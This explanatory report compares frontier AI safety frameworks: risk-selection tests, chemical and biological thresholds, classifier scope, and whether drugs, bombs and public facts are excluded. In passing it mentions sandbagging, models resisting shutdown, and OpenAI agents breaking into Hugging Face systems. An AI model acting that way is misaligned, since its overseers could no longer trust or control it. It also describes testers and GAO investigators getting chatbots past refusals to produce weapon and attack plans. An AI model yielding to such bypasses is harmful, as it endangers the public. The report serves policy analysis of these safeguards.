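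A harm passes the last test if it is felt immediately or cannot feasibly be remedied. A cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity is felt immediately, so it passes even if engineers can restore the supply. An engineered epidemic may take months to reach its full toll, but it passes if nobody has a feasible way to stop it. The test excludes harms that are both slow and repairable, such as a gradual loss of skills among workers who rely on AI, if retraining could restore those skills. Meta acknowledges that a harm can be catastrophic and still fail its tests because it unfolds gradually or is partly remediable. It leaves such harms to its other safety processes.

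### How bad, or how easy to manage?

Only the severity test directly measures how bad a harm is, though the last test does so in part, because permanent damage is worse than repairable damage. But a harm's speed is a poor measure of its size, since a slow harm can kill as many people as a sudden one. Speed matters mainly because it determines how long governments, companies and the public have to respond. That is a good reason to prioritize sudden harms, as long as someone responds to the slow ones.

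Plausibility and novelty help a company judge whether its safeguards would reduce a harm. If a model could not plausibly lead to the harm, or if people can cause it just as easily without the model, blocking the model's answers prevents very little. These are fair reasons to leave even a terrible harm out of a framework for AI models.

Measurability is harder to defend as a condition for inclusion. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". By that description, the list reflects what OpenAI can already evaluate and guard against as well as what it fears most.

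One practical argument for the test is that a capability threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. A company that promised safeguards against an unmeasurable ability would have to apply them to every model or guess which ones needed them, and outsiders could not check the decision. Limiting the main list to what the company can test also makes its promises more credible.

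But whether a harm is measurable depends partly on how much effort a company puts into measuring it. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and said it had built new evaluations for it, including some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Five months earlier, OpenAI had stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasive abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. In its legal document of May 2026, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better answer to manipulation than testing before it. Even if OpenAI is right, two companies with similar resources reached opposite conclusions about whether to test for the same harm, so the difficulty of measuring it cannot fully explain their choices.

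AI self-improvement passed all five of OpenAI's tests, while nuclear weapons did not, even though the consequences of nuclear weapons are well known and OpenAI says a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". Self-improvement may have passed partly because an AI company can easily measure it by observing how much its own research has sped up. Google DeepMind says it may use this kind of internal information to judge whether a model has reached its research thresholds.

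Labs would do better to use measurability to decide how to respond to a harm, rather than whether to respond at all. OpenAI's Research Categories already work somewhat like this. For example, if a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI can assume a cautious upper limit for its abilities instead of relying on the test score. For nuclear risks, it can strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. These responses don't require a precise threshold, but the harm must be on one of OpenAI's two lists, and OpenAI left persuasion off both.

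### The European list

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have less freedom to choose. They must assess the Code's four areas of risk (CBRN, cyber, manipulation and loss of control), even if their own selection tests would exclude some of them. They must also look for other systemic risks that could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These could include discrimination or damage to mental health on a large enough scale. A harm can count even if it is gradual or was already possible in 2021.

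Google DeepMind's list comes closest to the four required areas. The company is also the only one of the three largest developers without a separate compliance document, so its framework may have to serve both its own aims and the law. Anthropic's voluntary policy lacks thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation, while OpenAI's policy lacks one for manipulation and treats much of loss of control as a research topic.

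OpenAI fills those gaps in its legal document, though some additions are thin. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". The Code, as quoted by METR, calls for measurable tiers for each systemic risk a company identifies, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's public document is only a summary of the framework it prepares for the EU, so the full version may contain more.

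The legal document also covers nuclear weapons, as part of CBRN, but its two higher CBRN tiers refer only to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says it builds safeguards mainly against those. It promises further research and consultation with national security officials on nuclear and radiological risks, much as it does in the Preparedness Framework. The law lengthened OpenAI's list of harms, but not every addition has a threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards.

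When a company says that its framework "covers" a harm, it could mean that it will study and monitor the harm, or that it has set a threshold for it. Only a threshold ties a test result to safeguards that must be in place before release. The difference matters for anyone who wants to widen a framework, because if a legislator requires a company to assess a harm, the company can comply by describing how it will study and monitor that harm.

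### What outside reviewers found

For its survey, METR compared twelve company policies, identified nine common elements and quoted the relevant passages without scoring them. According to its summary, eleven of the policies cover biological weapons, six cover automated AI research, and only two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, cover manipulation.

Earlier in 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The agreement deserves some weight because many specialists contributed to these policies. But the companies did not reach their conclusions independently. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's selection tests and consults the Forum, whose members include its competitors, and Google DeepMind cites the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. If one early framework overlooked a harm, the others could easily have copied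 the omission.

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, produced a stricter assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the company's framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

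Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. On risk identification, the area closest to the question of scope, the median was 16%, and combining the best existing practices would have earned 47%.

The frameworks were weakest on commitments to look for dangers that companies had not already named, where most companies scored close to zero. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks tend to start from set categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and lack a process for detecting new threats. They see a related weakness in how companies define the risk they will tolerate, on which no company scored as high as 25%. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them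 in measurable terms.

Cohere's result shows why a framework shouldn't be judged by the length of its list of harms. Cohere's policy names several harms that larger companies leave out, but the review's scores depend on clear methods and commitments, and naming a harm is only a small part of those. A company with a short list could therefore score well if it explained how it chose those harms and how it would add new ones.

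Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have limits. They assessed the companies' written frameworks, and practice may be better or worse. They mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and another team might have scored some passages differently. Several frameworks have also changed since. Meta's version 2, for example, describes regular workshops in which experts look for new catastrophic outcomes, followed by new tests for any they find. But those outcomes must still meet the same four selection tests, so a slow and repairable harm would not qualify.

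The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader comparison called the AI Safety Index. According to Stelling and colleagues, its 33 indicators in six domains cover company practices well beyond the frameworks. The index is therefore more useful for judging a company's overall safety work than for judging whether its framework covers the right harms.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

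OpenAI's list may soon change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its new model Astra was approaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that much of the framework dated from 2023 and that its models were now reaching thresholds first set out in it.

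The changes OpenAI described mainly concern how it develops models. It is strengthening monitoring and introducing safeguards earlier in development. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% computational overhead. Neither report mentions a new category of harm or a change to the five selection tests.

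In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached a Critical level. But on 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the existing framework.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was working on a framework for these practices, which could become part of the rewritten Preparedness Framework or a separate document. A requirement tied to training runs could protect against dangers that nobody has listed, but it would not by itself settle which harms should have thresholds.

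OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the Preparedness Framework as of early December 2026. The framework still has three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories, and OpenAI still handles persuasion outside it.

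## Within chemistry and biology, what exactly sets off the stronger safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could give someone with basic scientific training substantial help with a known weapon. The higher one mainly concerns skilled teams and new weapons. Tests have rarely shown clearly whether a model has reached either threshold, and Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether its model needed them. The new classifiers in those safeguards at first covered biological weapons but not chemical ones.

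### Four thresholds compared

Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. OpenAI uses the High and Critical levels of its framework. The table follows the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's framework.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Which weapons | Baseline | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
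| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None in the wording | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Known chemical or biological threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Meaningful help that enables them to create the threat |
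| CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Novel chemical or biological weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | The best AI models of 2023 | Work that would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists |
| Critical | An expert, or nobody | Highly dangerous novel threats; for a model working alone, regulated or novel biological threats | None in the wording | Development of the threat by the expert, or its full production by the model alone |

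Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold are similar, but a model could meet one without meeting the other. CB-1 covers help given to people with a basic technical background, while High specifies a relevant one, so a civil engineer might count under CB-1 but not under High. CB-1 also requires help with using the weapon, while High only requires help with creating a threat. A model that helped a graduate make a toxin but not spread it could reach High without reaching CB-1.

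CB-1's predecessor, CBRN-3, was broader. It covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, including nuclear and radiological ones, so read literally, help with any one stage was enough. But the main text of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes attackers who "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, so Anthropic may have meant the whole process all along.

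A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat, whether new or known, without human intervention. Neither of Anthropic's thresholds covers this directly, because both describe help to people.

OpenAI treats chemistry and biology as one category. Because biological weapons could do more harm, it prioritizes biology tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category. These tests could miss a model that is better at chemistry than biology. In June 2026, specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic rated its help with chemical weapons higher than the median rating for biology.

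The consequences of crossing the higher thresholds also differ. OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It lists much stronger protection of model weights only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

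### Agreement about novices

Labs agree more widely on the lower thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all adopted versions of the same biological threshold, which the Forum calls "non-expert uplift". A model reaches this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats.

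The versions differ in ways that could matter. Only Google's mentioned casualties, describing a low-resourced actor who becomes substantially more able to cause a mass casualty event. Amazon's required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, which is a much higher bar than succeeding once. Microsoft's classified meaningful help to someone with a science education as high risk, and significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person as critical.

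All the companies qualified the help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers still have to judge what such words mean. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, one company could call the increase significant because the chance had doubled, while another could dismiss it because 98 out of 100 novices would still fail.

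The Forum also warns that information alone may not be enough to create a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. A company's announcement that its model has crossed the threshold therefore does not mean that any graduate can now build a biological weapon. For this reason, the Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards.

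The labs agreed less about experts. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had thresholds for help to highly skilled people. Anthropic's threshold, CBRN-4, concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes, and a model could meet it by substantially speeding up their existing work. Anthropic has since rewritten this threshold more than once.

### From helping experts to replacing them

Anthropic said it revised the novel-weapons threshold in Version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier wording appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and the update between the two versions changed only governance.

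| | Version 3.1, April 2026 | Current wording, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| The model's contribution | Significant help | A functional substitute for scarce human expertise |
| The task | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process from designing an agent to deploying it |
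| The scale of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

Anthropic lowered the amount of harm required to meet its threshold and raised the amount of help a model must provide. A footnote now contains the scale of harm, the description of the team, and an estimate of how many specialists have the relevant expertise ("hundreds"). The old threshold had "novel" in its title but not in its definition, so a known weapon could have counted if it threatened enough damage.

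Two hypothetical cases show that the new threshold is broader than the old one in one respect and narrower in another. In the first, a model replaces a specialist whom a small team could never have recruited, and the team designs a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19. This meets the new threshold but not the old one, which required harm far beyond that of COVID-19. In the second, a model cuts a team's work on a much worse pathogen from six years to two, but the team still needs its specialist. This would probably have met the old threshold, but it doesn't meet the new one.

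The change mattered within two weeks of taking effect. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, and the same model with extra safeguards, called Claude Fable 5, to the public. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, although without its safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic took the same position on its models generally in its August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

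"Significantly uplift" is very close to the old threshold's "significantly help". It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, because that also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. But to conclude that it had not, Anthropic would have had to rely on the scale of the harm, whereas now it can rely on the model's failure to replace a specialist.

There is a good case for the new test. Any capable research assistant helps an expert team, so a threshold based on significant help would eventually cover most strong models and be a poor measure of their danger. But a model that replaces a rare specialist increases the number of groups that could attempt an attack. The new wording also gives testers a concrete comparison between what a team achieves with the model and what a leading specialist would contribute.

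Yet teams that already have specialists are dangerous too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and adds that frontier models could accelerate them. By Anthropic's own account, acceleration is a serious danger, but it no longer crosses the threshold on its own. A separate threshold for acceleration, with its own safeguards, would close that gap while keeping the clearer test of substitution.

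### What the tests have found

The most direct evidence about novices comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They compared 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models while the others had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The groups were about equal in size, so this was roughly four people compared with five.

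The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could plausibly have cut the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. Some companies would surely call an increase that large "significant". The participants also used models from mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a current model.

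Brent and McKelvey (2025) took a much less reassuring view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a model can give sound guidance that a beginner still fails to carry out in the lab. The thresholds don't specify how much of that practical difficulty a model must remove to meet them.

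Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 mostly involved people with far more training than the novices in CB-1. In one chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic calls this a non-expert exercise, but PhD chemists are hardly the novices CB-1 describes. It also reports significant uplift over the group without the model, though three people is a very small comparison group.

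The specialists who tested the model's help with chemical weapons also found clear limits. The model made arithmetic errors, gave inconsistent estimates and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. Some of its instructions for larger-scale production would have required trained chemists. These weaknesses matter most for novices, who are least able to spot mistakes.

The strongest sign in biology that the model might be approaching CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six PhD-level biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with a language-model expert to design ways to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours, and the graders estimated that such plans would have taken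 an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

This suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge, which is what CB-2 is about. But there were only six teams, all of which used the model, and the 72.5 days were estimated, not measured. The teams also produced only plans on paper, whereas CB-2 requires a team to design, test and deploy a weapon.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was too weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from critical errors to replace most leading experts. It called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and said the model might already be able to replace experts in a few areas. It also expected the model to speed up well-resourced teams and materially improve their chances of developing a novel biological weapon.

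*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. The decision depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that, in an automated test of RNA design, human participants had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic also disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside testers a near-final version to examine for other dangers.

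OpenAI designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity and said it was the company's first model at that level. This suggests that no earlier OpenAI model had reached Critical for biology and chemistry either.

### Acting when the answer is unclear

Under the rule described in Anthropic's 2025 announcement of ASL-3, the company had to apply the higher standard if a model reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The rule was designed to prevent the release of a dangerous model while the company was still waiting for proof from its tests.

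Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, though its results on biological tasks were improving. It could no longer make that judgement about Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better on several tests. Some outside testers said the model behaved differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, improved less and did not come near the threshold.

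A year later, the question about known weapons was still open. Anthropic said it was difficult to determine "with full confidence" whether a model passed CB-1, and it treated Mythos 5 as having passed, citing specific, actionable information from the model that could save even experts substantial time. That is only indirect evidence of how much it would help novices, but it can be enough under a precautionary rule.

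As a side effect, the rule gives a company less reason to find out whether its model needs the safeguards once they are in place. Anthropic says it may analyse whether a model has crossed a threshold in less detail when existing protections already keep the risk low, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it may leave the public without a firm answer about CB-1. It also makes it harder to tell when a company could safely relax the safeguards.

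When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed CB-1, it treated the model as having crossed, but when it was unsure about CB-2, it decided the model had not. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far below CB-2, which would have been hard to do while saying that the model might already replace leading experts in a few areas.

In practice Anthropic still acted much as it would have if a model had crossed the threshold. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biology and limited Mythos 5's biological capabilities to vetted users. The plan for CB-2 likewise calls for ASL-3-strength protections over a wider range of uses. The weights were less secure. Anthropic believed that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights,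 though it did not think such states were prioritising this.

A precautionary rule is easier to follow when the safeguards are less disruptive. Classifiers add some cost and block some legitimate questions, but a company can still sell the model. OpenAI's rule for Critical would stop development, so a company that applied it on suspicion alone could lose its newest model. The more drastic the response, the more tempted a company will be to demand clear proof first, even though the danger is also greater at the higher level.

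### Biology first, chemistry later

The first ASL-3 safeguards covered much less than CBRN-3, the threshold that triggered them. According to a footnote in Anthropic's report on the safeguards, the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons", although the company was considering adding some other threats. The model was still trained to refuse dangerous chemistry questions, but the new classifiers didn't cover them.

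Even within biology, the classifiers had a narrow target. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists and concluded that most of the risk came from help with long processes that require repeated interactions. These processes demand knowledge and practical skill, and often fail at one or more difficult steps. The safeguards therefore focused on extended work towards a weapon and on universal jailbreaks, and left out single pieces of commonly available information.

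To train the classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses into three groups: those that were prohibited, those that were clearly permissible, and those that could be legitimate but were relevant to a weapons threat. It generated artificial conversations for each group and trained the classifiers to block the harmful ones. The scope of the safeguards therefore depends partly on how the company sorts uses, even if the threshold stays the same.

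The footnote limiting the safeguards to biology led to a public dispute. Testers announced that they had got past the new safeguards and obtained what looked like instructions for a chemical weapon. Critics took this as a sign that ASL-3 would do little more than inconvenience a serious attacker, and one estimated that someone could defeat almost any model's protections in about ten hours. Defenders replied that the classifiers weren't meant to cover chemical weapons, so the result showed little about how well the classifiers worked. The testers acknowledged that they had missed the footnote.

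The defenders were right about the scope, but it was easy to misunderstand because Anthropic's announcement described the measures as protection against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main text should have said that the measures covered only one of the four. The defenders also doubted that an attacker could tell a working answer from a plausible but wrong one, and pointed out that repeated attempts would be easier to catch through monitoring.

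The same testers later spent roughly 40 hours finding a weakness that did affect biology, which they reported and Anthropic fixed. This is better evidence for the critics than the chemical case, since it concerned the weapons the classifiers were built to cover, but it also shows the repair process working as intended. Forty hours is little for a group planning a long weapons project, but a method is less useful to them if it stops working once the company discovers it.

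Anthropic did add chemical weapons, apparently within nine months, though the exact date is unclear. A goal dated 19 February 2026 in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the classifiers as "focused on chemical and biological weapons", and the June system card refers to ASL-3 classifiers for harmful chemical and biological use on all recent frontier models. Biology has remained prominent in testing. The February goal was for Anthropic to match its outside testers at finding jailbreaks. In October, Anthropic announced that it had met this goal, having compared results on its biological weapons classifiers.

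By then the scope had also grown far beyond work on weapons, as Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic narrowed the block in August to allow more everyday health and education questions, but it still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, even though such work is often legitimate. All this happened below the CB-2 threshold, so the threshold alone did not determine how much the safeguards covered.

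The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers also did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers described in CB-1. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

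## Why are drug making and commonly available information left out?

Safety frameworks generally leave out drug making, ordinary bombs and facts that anyone can look up. The usual reasons are that a single act of misuse harms few people, that the information is already public, and that strict safeguards would get in the way of students and doctors. These reasons are convincing for individual facts and fairly convincing for drug making. They are weaker for bombings, which can kill well over 50 people and require fewer rare skills than making a biological weapon.

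### What companies and lawmakers exclude

When Anthropic announced ASL-3 in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to address problems unrelated to CBRN weapons, which leaves out drugs and ordinary explosives, or to defend against jailbreaks that work only for some questions. They were also not meant to stop people from extracting "commonly available single pieces of information", such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, although they might do so incidentally.

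These exclusions follow from Anthropic's focus on long weapons projects, which its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says would take dozens of answers over weeks or months. One formula gives an attacker almost no help with such a project, and a jailbreak that works for one question in ten leaves most of the work undone. Anthropic provisionally excluded threats that don't involve sustained use, and it acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough.

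*California SB 53* (2025) excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exclusion among several amendments that narrowed the original bill, along with the removal of a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

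### The rules that still apply

Drug making and bombs still break the companies' ordinary rules. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from illegally producing, acquiring, selling or distributing controlled substances. It doesn't name the use of illegal drugs, as an earlier Anthropic policy did. The weapons clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, covers explosives in general and lists high-yield explosives in the same item as CBRN weapons. The usage policy therefore treats a truck bomb the same way as a nerve agent, although only the nerve agent has a capability threshold.

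OpenAI and Google have similar rules, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave, a model should refuse if the context points to illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine elsewhere. Google prohibits users from generating output that encourages or enables dangerous activities.

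The companies cited these rules in reply to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress and had just shown that people could get round them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Investigators gave two of the chatbots a scenario involving a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two a scenario involving a physical attack on the electrical grid. They met refusals, deleted answers and account suspensions, but got past them with common techniques and had an attack plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

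GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that an explosive design would work (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

The plans also had faults. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one attack date did not match any scheduled event, some maps were inaccurate, and some answers overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the bomb plans contained no invented details, which is hard to reconcile with the wrong date because only the bomb plans gave exact dates.

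ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators ran the test once on each chatbot, so the results cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Still, a single success is enough to show that a determined user can get through baseline safeguards. The results are not evidence about the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, because neither scenario involved biology.

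### How many people one act can harm

A single act of drug making rarely comes near any severity threshold. Someone who makes a bad batch with a model's help might kill one customer or several, while SB 53 requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident and OpenAI's framework requires thousands. Whether companies should add up deaths from many separate acts is another dispute.

In 1995, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, more than three times SB 53's death threshold. Yet SB 53 would not cover a similar attack that people planned with a chatbot, because an ordinary bomb is not a CBRN weapon and the model would not be acting on its own. OpenAI's voluntary framework is more consistent in excluding such an attack, since 168 deaths are far below its threshold of "thousands".

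Lawmakers could defend the weapons list by arguing that AI adds less to a bombing than to a biological attack. That may be true, but this claim about uplift doesn't follow from the number of people a bomb can kill, and someone would have to test it.

People also use chatbots to plan attacks outside tests. ABC News reports that authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. These reports do not show how much the AI contributed. People planned shootings long before chatbots existed, and a gunman may use a chatbot for steps he could have managed alone.

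### Facts that anyone can look up

One argument for not restricting public information is that a chatbot's refusal to repeat a formula printed in an encyclopedia stops almost no attackers and frustrates everyone else who asks. A company that took responsibility for every dangerous fact in print would have to block much of what school chemistry courses teach.

But a person can have access to every fact and still be unable to put them together. Suppose a task depends on ten facts, and a beginner has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is only about 35%. If a model raises the chance for each fact to 99%, the chance of finding all ten rises to about 90%. The model more than doubles the beginner's chance of finding the full set, even though its help with any single fact looks trivial.

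Unlike a traditional search engine, a model can also choose between sources that disagree, identify a missing step, or adapt a plan to the equipment someone has. GAO found that the information in its tests "wasn't new", but that the chatbots could turn it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

That comparison is the weakest part of GAO's case, because GAO did not measure how long the same work would take without AI. Anthropic objected that the tests had no such baseline and so could not measure uplift. According to IBTimes UK, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. A better test would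 include a comparison group with only a search engine, as trials in biology do, and keep graders from knowing which group wrote each plan.

According to its reply, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses. FedScoop mentions three that OpenAI said fell short of its policies. If those were the only three, either they contained most of what mattered in GAO's plan, or the investigators built much of the plan from their own research and answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. The second possibility would support the assembly argument, because a filter that judges each answer separately would miss a plan made of harmless-looking parts. It would also support OpenAI's complaint that GAO did not clearly separate ChatGPT's contribution from everything else.

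The ASL-3 design focuses on long series of answers, so it already addresses the risk of someone piecing information together within its own field. Leaving out common facts is sensible there. But no equivalent protection exists for bombs or drugs, where someone may need far less help. Anthropic concedes that even a weapons maker might get a useful plan from a short exchange and carry it out later without the model. It thinks sustained advice is far more likely to matter, but says it isn't confident about how likely the quicker route is.

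SB 53's exclusion is more open to the assembly argument because it depends so heavily on the phrase "substantially similar form", which the statute does not define. Suppose a model combines passages from 30 technical papers, two of them in German, into one set of instructions and corrects a mistake in one of the papers. A developer could argue that every piece was public. A regulator could reply that nobody had published the instructions in anything like that form. The regulator's reading fits the phrase better, because the law concerns "expert-level assistance", and an expert usually helps by explaining and adapting published knowledge.

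The exclusion also applies whether or not the user would have found or understood the material. A capability threshold for novices is based on the difference between what they can do with and without the model, so an obscure paper matters little if hardly any novice could find or follow it. Under SB 53, the same paper may be enough to exclude the model's output from the definition. The legal test is easier to apply, because looking for a published source is easier than running a trial with novices, but it is a poor guide to how much the model helps.

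The public source has to be something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse dangerous output because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Otherwise, one model's dangerous output could be used to excuse the same output from later models. It is less clear what happens when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website and another model repeats it.

### What text cannot supply

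Even with instructions, drug makers and bombers still have to get materials, avoid the police and carry out practical steps without injuring themselves. Walsh told Cybernews that the AI can't go to the store for you. ABC News also mentions a case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

Suppose the task in the earlier example also has five practical steps, and the beginner has an even chance of managing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. The model then more than doubles the overall chance of success, from about 1.1% with search alone to about 2.8%, but about 97 out of 100 attempts still fail.

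This is a good argument for caution about any claim that a chatbot "gives" someone a weapon, but a poor one for the frameworks' current scope. Biological weapons require rarer skills and more difficult laboratory work than ordinary bombs, yet companies set thresholds only for the biological weapons. If practical difficulty decided which harms to cover, companies would cover bombs first. The frameworks make sense only if the much greater scale of a biological attack outweighs its lower chance of success.

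Models can also help with some of the practical problems. One of the chatbots in the grid scenario at first refused to explain how to get the necessary materials but later did, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. A bomb plan listed shops where the attacker could buy supplies. Cybernews reports Walsh's comparison with a travel agent, in which a chatbot can plan a holiday and an AI agent may one day be able to book it. An agent that could order materials would remove some of the difficulty, but it would also leave payment records and delivery addresses that police could find.

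Making drugs also takes some of the same skills as making toxic weapons. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early classifier, graders checked answers about chemical weapons for details such as the right starting material and how to purify it. Illegal drug makers need the same kinds of detail. A model that coaches someone through either kind of synthesis may therefore teach them part of the other.

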